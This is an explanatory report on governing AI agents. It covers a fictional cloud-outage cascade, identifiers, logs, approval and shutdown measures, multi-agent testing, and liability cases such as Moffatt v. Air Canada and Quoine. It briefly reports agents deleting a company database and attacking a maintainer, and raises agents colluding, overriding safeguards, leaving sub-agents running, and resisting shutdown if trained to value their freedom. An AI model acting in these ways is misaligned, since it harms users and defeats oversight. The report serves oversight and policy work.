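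Scenarios can help planners who don't believe any of them will come true. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* sets out five futures, from a collapse of interest in AI to very rapid growth in its abilities, so that policymakers can test policies against all five and keep the ones that still work. The oil company Shell made this method famous in the early 1970s. Its planners had worked through a sharp rise in oil prices before one happened in 1973, and the company adapted faster than most of its rivals.

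An exercise can also expose a missing procedure, however likely or unlikely the event it describes. Amazon's engineers had no procedure for the collapse of their lease manager in October 2025, and they might have discovered the gap by talking through a long database outage. Shoch and Hupp's emergency stop is probably the best example. They had no evidence that a worm would run away and no clear idea of how it might, but the precaution took little effort and worked against a fault they had not predicted. Unlike Brunner's novel, their 100 crashed machines were real evidence about worms.

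A scenario can suggest what to test and prepare for, but evidence for its mechanism must come from elsewhere. Although Lichfield admits that his cascade is fiction and that experts could quibble with the details, they are worth checking because some have happened and others are guesses.

### The 2028 cascade, link by link

| What happens in the story | What is known | What the story assumes |
|---|---|---|
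| A small bug at a major provider takes down many services | Cloud outages did this in October and November 2025 | Very little |
| Companies' agents start servers at other cloud firms | Companies already switch to backup servers automatically | Many keep a working copy with a rival provider, and all switch at once |
| Agents at those firms take the rush for an attack and restrict customers | Automatic defences sometimes block genuine traffic | Several firms make the same mistake, and nobody corrects it quickly |
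| Companies switch to their own servers, and agents at power utilities impose blackouts | Utilities do cut customers off when supply runs short | The extra demand is large enough, and agents may make the cuts |
| Self-driving cars pull over and block ambulances | Such cars have stopped in traffic during a power cut | There are millions of them, and they can't clear the road without the cloud |
| Small investors' agents throw the markets into chaos | Trading programs can amplify price moves | The agents stay online, and trading halts come too late |

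The rush to other cloud firms is the most original part of the story, and it is fairly believable. It resembles the retries that keep an overloaded service from recovering, except that the extra requests go to competitors. The main obstacle is the cost of keeping a full copy of a business with a second provider, which an agent cannot avoid by starting empty servers. A rival provider might also run out of machines, which would lock customers out even if no agent mistook them for attackers.

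The blackouts are the least plausible part of the scenario. If 10,000 companies each drew an extra 100 kilowatts for their own servers, they would need 1 gigawatt in total, about the output of one large power station. US demand peaks at around 750 gigawatts in summer. Grid operators keep reserves in case a large station fails without warning, and the cloud data centres that had lost the work would use less power. A local shortage would still be possible. The best-known scare at data centres involved a sudden drop in demand. In July 2024, about 60 of them in northern Virginia switched to their own generators after a fault on a power line, and demand fell by 1,500 megawatts at once. Operators had to reduce generation, but there was no blackout.

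The story would work without the blackouts. Its cars stop because they depend on the cloud, and its trading agents respond to price swings, so both could happen with the power on. This limits how far Yudkowsky's point about long stories applies here. Multiplying the probabilities of all the links gives the probability of this exact disaster, but a planner wants the probability of any serious cascade, which must be higher.

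Something similar happened to real cars on 20 December 2025, less than four weeks after the column appeared, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis are designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to the company's staff to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed, and cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service. The incident supports the mechanism described in the column but not the scale, because Waymo had only a few thousand cars in the whole country.

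There is good evidence that trading programs can amplify one another's moves, but the market chaos is hard to square with the rest of the story. Small investors' agents run on cloud servers, and by this point the cloud firms are restricting their customers. Many of the agents would be offline, and the others might find few buyers. The losses of "trillions" are plausible even without a great disaster, because US shares are worth more than $60 trillion and a 5% fall, about the size of the sudden drop in 2010, would erase more than $3 trillion.

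The assumption about mistaken defences would be among the easiest of these to check. A cloud company could run an exercise in which 1,000 genuine new customers arrive within a minute, and count how many its defences block.

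## Proposals for control and accountability

An exercise can show a cloud company how its defences treat a rush of customers, but in a real rush the company may not know whose agents it is blocking. Similarly, Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, did not know whose agent had attacked him.

### Finding out whose agent it is

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) suggest that agents attach identifiers to what they send out, for example as a line in a request to a website. An identifier may show only that an AI agent is involved, or it may point to one running copy of an agent. It can also link to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the agent's tools and goals, and the people responsible for it. If an agent runs a financial scam, a regulator could match the identifier on a transfer to the card and ask the company running the agent to shut it down.

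The same paper discusses activity logs, which record an agent's inputs and outputs. The company that runs an agent can log everything the agent does, whereas a website can log only the requests it receives. Investigators could combine the logs of several agents to trace how a mistake passed from one to the next, which is often the hardest thing to establish after an interaction failure.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to shared systems outside the agents, which they compare to traffic lights as opposed to driving lessons. One such system, identity binding, links an agent to a legal person. That person's name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for a court case, as internet providers already do with their customers' names. Websites could also open a separate channel for agents. If a harmful message were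 spreading from agent to agent, the site could close that channel without cutting off people.

These systems are of little use until many companies recognise the same labels, so *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that governments support common standards.

The main drawback of logging what agents do is the loss of privacy. Once an agent does someone's shopping, banking and correspondence, its log is a record of that person's life. Companies that run models have therefore promised some business customers not to keep logs. Under Google's 2024 version of this promise, logs lasted 72 hours, so an investigator who heard of a problem a week later would have found nothing. Chan and colleagues suggest releasing only totals in most cases, and identifiable records only to someone who can show a compelling need. That would prevent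 casual snooping, but thieves could still steal the records and governments could still demand them.

Identifiers also fail when people don't want their agents identified. Anyone can download a model and run it on their own computer, with no company in between to attach a label. Cloud firms might notice a thousand such agents because of the computing power they use, but they wouldn't notice one agent on a laptop. A website could turn away unlabelled agents, but it would first have to distinguish them from people, and the usual puzzles for this are unreliable. This objection applies most to deliberate misuse. Most owners whose agents do accidental harm had no reason to hide beforehand. Crane, whose agent deleted PocketOS's database, would probably have readily accepted a label.

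*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace unregistered agents. An investigator gives the agent a "canary", a distinctive piece of text, during an ordinary exchange. The company that supplies the model then searches its records for the canary and finds the customer. In tests, exact phrases worked almost perfectly when the owner was not trying to hide. For owners who filter or reword incoming text, the study uses canaries based on meaning, which an agent cannot discard without doing its task worse. The method might well have identified the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh, since that agent used commercial models. It cannot help when the model runs on the owner's own machine or the supplier has kept no records.

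A label may also carry a certificate, for example that an auditor has checked how the agent handles private data. Such certificates may be unreliable. Chan and colleagues' 2025 paper cites TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because sites with more to hide benefited more from a seal.

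### Permissions, approval and interruption

Knowing who owns an agent helps after it has caused harm. Most advice on preventing harm relies on three measures that Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI recommended in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (December 2023): restricting the actions an agent can take, having a person approve the most consequential ones, and making sure that someone can always stop the agent.

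Official guidance has since taken up many of these proposals. Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, advises companies to limit an agent's tools and data before using it, make specific people responsible for it, and require approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a voluntary initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026 and asked how existing standards for identity and access could apply to them.

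Narrow permissions would have saved PocketOS's database, and they have few drawbacks when the job is predictable. But people use AI agents largely because they work out the steps themselves, so an owner often can't list the necessary permissions in advance. If the list is too short, the agent can't finish the job, and the owner is tempted to give it access to everything.

Approval requires what Chan and colleagues call an oversight layer, which consists of a monitor that flags doubtful actions and a screen where someone can reject them. Banks check for card fraud in a similar way. The layer also records who approved each action, which helps to establish responsibility later.

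Human approval becomes impractical when there are too many requests. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, a monitor flags some of them for approval, and each check takes a minute. If the monitor flags 1% of the actions, one person spends 1 hour and 40 minutes a day on approvals. If it flags 10%, the checks take almost 17 hours, nearly all of them on harmless actions, and people stop reading the requests. A second AI model could do the checking, but a good one adds to the cost of every action and a cheap one misses more. Companies that sell agents may also not offer fine-grained control if they earn money from the agents' purchases.

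An agent can be hard to interrupt because it may have started other agents. Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that there was no method for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent, so an operator could stop the first agent and leave its sub-agents running. Stopping an agent can also do damage. If an agent manages deliveries to a hospital, someone has to take over at once, and after a year of automation there may be nobody able to do so.

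When prevention fails, undoing an agent's action can limit the harm. Banks already reverse fraudulent payments, and Chan and colleagues propose similar rollbacks for agents' actions. Rollbacks cannot undo an injury, however, and they create moral hazard, since owners who expect to undo mistakes have less reason to supervise their agents. If a payment is reversed after the goods have shipped, the merchant may end up paying for a customer's careless agent. Chan and colleagues suggest charging for the right to a rollback, as an insurer charges a premium.

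### Testing agents together

All these measures apply to one agent at a time. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents in groups to see whether they collude, manipulate one another or override safeguards together. They also recommend long simulations with unscripted outcomes, and studies of how well such simulations predict what happens in real use.

The cost of testing agents together rises quickly with the number of products. Twenty widely used agents form 1,140 different groups of three, and an update to any one agent affects 171 of those groups. If each agent is updated once a month, retesting every affected group would take 41,040 tests a year, not counting larger groups. Testers would have to choose the combinations most likely to cause problems, and the conflicts between Wikipedia's bots suggest that people are poor at guessing which those are. It is also unclear who should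 pay. A company that tests its agent with its competitors' agents bears the whole cost of work that benefits everyone, and the competitors may refuse to take part. A public laboratory is probably the most realistic solution.

Monitoring groups of agents in real use would catch some problems that testing misses. Chan and colleagues (2024) imagine an alarm that goes off when many agents move money at once, or when their prices move together. But prices often move together for innocent reasons, such as petrol stations all charging more when oil becomes more expensive. Monitoring would also require pooling data from many companies, which would give whoever ran the system a great deal of power.

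Regulators could instead limit correlated behaviour directly. They might cap the share of a market's agents that run on one model, make agents act at different times, or require different settings. Kohli's simulations suggest that varying the risk rules does more to reduce market crashes than varying the model. Circuit breakers limit the damage when agents act alike. Requiring variety would make some firms use a model or setting they consider second-best for the benefit of others. Firms will also have trouble seeing the need, since each knows only what its own agents do.

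### Reporting and investigating failures

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes infrastructure for agents as less mature for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour. Chan and colleagues noted in 2025 that several groups collect reports of AI incidents, but no mechanism yet commits a government or the industry to respond to them.

One proposed system would let both people and agents file reports. If agent A sends agent B a harmful instruction, the company running A may never learn what happened to B, but B could report it. Such reports would also be one of the few sources of information about agents running on private computers. But agents can also write any number of convincing false reports. An attacker might send 10,000 of them to bury a real one, so the system would need a way to establish who is behind each report.

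Companies have good reason to keep quiet about their failures. Aviation encourages reporting by offering confidentiality. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the report arrives within ten days. This produces far more reports, but it doesn't help victims find out whom to sue.

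An AI investigator with powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board could investigate serious accidents. The board can demand evidence about a plane crash, and parties to a lawsuit for damages cannot use its report, so witnesses have less to fear from it. Wijk and colleagues had no such powers at OpenAI. The AI investigator would need staff who can read millions of words of transcripts, and most people with that skill work for the companies it would investigate.

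### Agency law

An investigation can establish what happened without deciding who pays. On that question, Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, looks to agency law, the common-law rules for people who act on behalf of others. Under these rules, an employee who signs a contract within the scope of the job binds the company. A program is not an agent in this legal sense, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. Kolt therefore uses agency law as a guide to the problems, without claiming that courts already apply it to software.

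Agency law is a useful guide because the problems of delegating work are old. Suppose an owner tells a software agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a shopping site within a few months, but doesn't say which products it may sell, whether it must ask before risking the whole sum, or whether it can hand part of the work to another agent. A human agent would have a duty of loyalty and would normally know more about the business than the owner does. The law deals with that imbalance through incentives, monitoring and punishment.

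Penalties such as fines and imprisonment do not work well on software agents. A fine does not deter a program that has no use for money. Developers could train agents to value their own funds or freedom, but that would give the agents a reason to cheat their owners or resist being switched off.

So the penalty has to fall on people, and more than one party may be responsible. One company trains the model, another builds the product, a third runs it, and a customer gives the instructions. Ordinary agency law could make matters worse, because a person's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control that person has over the agent. A firm could then reduce its liability by supervising less. Kolt prefers to ask who was best able to prevent the harm and who can pay for it.

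Agency law also makes people liable for carelessly choosing, training or supervising an agent, and Kolt thinks this liability could extend to those who design and run AI agents. But it covers only foreseeable harm, and an AI agent may do something nobody predicted. The law also holds specialists to a higher standard of care than generalists. A similar rule for software could discourage rich companies from building specialised medical or legal agents and leave that work to firms with fewer resources.

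*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) objects that this approach depends on common law and leaves out countries with civil, religious or customary law. That is a serious limitation for agents that trade across borders.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Courts have decided a few cases without a special legal theory for AI. The best known is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). According to the decision, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already travelled. Another page on the site ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

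Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. A British Columbia tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to trust one page more than another. The customer, Moffatt, had paid C$1,630.36 for two flights that should have cost C$979.48, so Air Canada owed the difference of C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

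The Air Canada chatbot case is a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts, and it does not prove that companies answer for whatever their AI says, although people often cite it that way. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other lawyers that week, thought the problem "only rather superficially analyzed". The tribunal based its decision on negligence, holding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but it did not explain what care would have been enough. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might win a similar case. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools, which seems right. The tribunal did not know what kind of chatbot it was, because Air Canada provided no information about it.

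### Whose knowledge counts

Contracts between two programs raise a harder problem because no person agrees to the particular terms. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

The trading firm B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 Quoine's software lost its connection to prices on other exchanges, and most orders disappeared from its market. The software also calculated that some customers who had traded with borrowed money could no longer cover their loans, so it began buying ether for them at any available price. The only offers came from B2C2's program, which had a preset price of 10 bitcoins per ether for times when it lacked market data. According to Asia Law Network, this was 250 times the normal rate. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoins. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and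 B2C2 sued.

Quoine relied on the rule of unilateral mistake. As *Algorithmic Contracts* explains, a contract is void at common law if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows of the mistake. But B2C2's program had no knowledge, and nobody at the firm was watching when it traded.

The court therefore looked at what the programmer knew. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* describes the test as whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and acted to take advantage of that. The trial court had considered only what the programmer was thinking while writing the software. The appeal court extended this period to the time the program made the contract. A programmer who discovers a month after writing the program that it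 is exploiting a fault, and leaves it running, can therefore no longer claim not to have known.

Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that B2C2 won, with four of the five judges upholding Quoine's liability for reversing the trades. The programmer had chosen the price of 10 to protect B2C2, not as a trap. The customers had wrongly assumed that the platform would never trade so far from the market price, but the majority also held that this mistake did not concern a term of the contract. The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the facts would have thought. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. That test seems fairer to the customers, but it would make every automated trade a little less certain.

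The majority's test suits programs that always give the same output for the same input, since a programmer can in principle work out what they will offer. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses systems whose output can vary for the same input. If a language model sets the price of 10 itself, no programmer chose that price, and the person who wrote the agent's instructions may know almost nothing relevant. A court that considered only what people knew would then favour the firm whose staff knew least, which resembles the reward for weak supervision in agency law.

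### One loss and three agents

Suppose a cold store, a supermarket and a haulier each use an AI agent. The cold store's agent raises the nightly price of a pallet space when free space runs low. The supermarket's agent orders goods earlier when storage prices rise, in case they rise further. The haulier's agent reserves space in the cold store when its lorries get busy, in case of delays.

After a warm weekend the store is fuller than usual, so the price goes up. The supermarket orders early, the haulier gets busy and reserves space, and the price goes up again. Each round takes a day and raises the price by 26%, within the store's 30% daily limit. After nine days the price has gone from €10 to €80, although much of the reserved space is empty. A fish importer who has to store 50 pallets for ten nights at that price pays €40,000 instead of €5,000.

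| Rule | What it provides | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | No firm can treat its agent as a separate party to blame | No agent told the importer anything false |
| *Quoine* | A contract can fail if the seller's programmer knew of the buyer's mistake | The importer knew the price and was wrong only about why it was high |
| Agency law | Firms answer for careless supervision | No firm could easily foresee the other two agents' rules |
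| Competition law | Firms may not agree on prices | Nobody agreed on anything, and the firms do not compete |
| Market Access Rule | Brokers must block orders that exceed preset limits | It covers only securities, and no agent exceeded its limit |

A court that wanted to compensate the importer would still have to divide the €35,000 loss among the three firms. If any one of the three agents had been absent, the loop would not have formed and almost nothing would have been lost. By the usual test of cause, each firm therefore caused the whole loss, and the three shares add up to €105,000. An equal split of €11,667 each is simple but does not reflect the differences between the firms.

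Kolt's criterion points to the cold store, which could see the reservations and the price together, could have checked whether real goods were on their way, and received the extra €35,000. That result is sensible here, but the other two firms would have no reason to change their agents, and in a chain of ten companies there might be none that could see the whole loop. With identifiers and logs, an investigator could reconstruct the nine days and prove the cause, but not that anyone was at fault. Hammond and colleagues list liability for harm that no single AI system caused as an unsolved problem.

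### The law at the end of 2026

The European Union's AI Act has no separate rules for agents, but its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include them. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The rule does not require an agent to name its owner or identify itself to another agent. Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

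The EU rules closest to the proposals above cover "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. They require logs, human oversight and a way to stop the system. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. Even then, the rules will mostly not cover agents that order stock or edit code.

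The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person no longer has to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. The directive would not help the fish importer, because it does not cover a business's purely financial loss, and none of the three agents was clearly defective.

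In the United States, most of the relevant law is state law. Almost every state has a statute under which two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it. Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and foreseeability is the weakest point in the importer's case. Another California law requires large developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It defines these incidents mostly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the PocketOS deletion would not have qualified.

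These state laws may not last. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) describes a December 2025 presidential order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and a March 2026 White House proposal that Congress override them. Neither measure by itself repealed any state law.

The Federal Reserve and two other US regulators have been asking banks how they control AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story of 13 October based on six unnamed sources. The regulators ask what limits a bank places on its agents, who approves the agents' actions, whether the bank can audit their decisions, how it would keep an agent from exceeding its authority, and how it would shut one down. They are still collecting answers and have not told banks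 what to do.

Euro zone supervisors want banks to be able to switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way, and have found significant gaps at some banks. They have also asked banks to map their use of AI, including at outside suppliers. This is the only reported request that might reveal how many banks depend on the same model.
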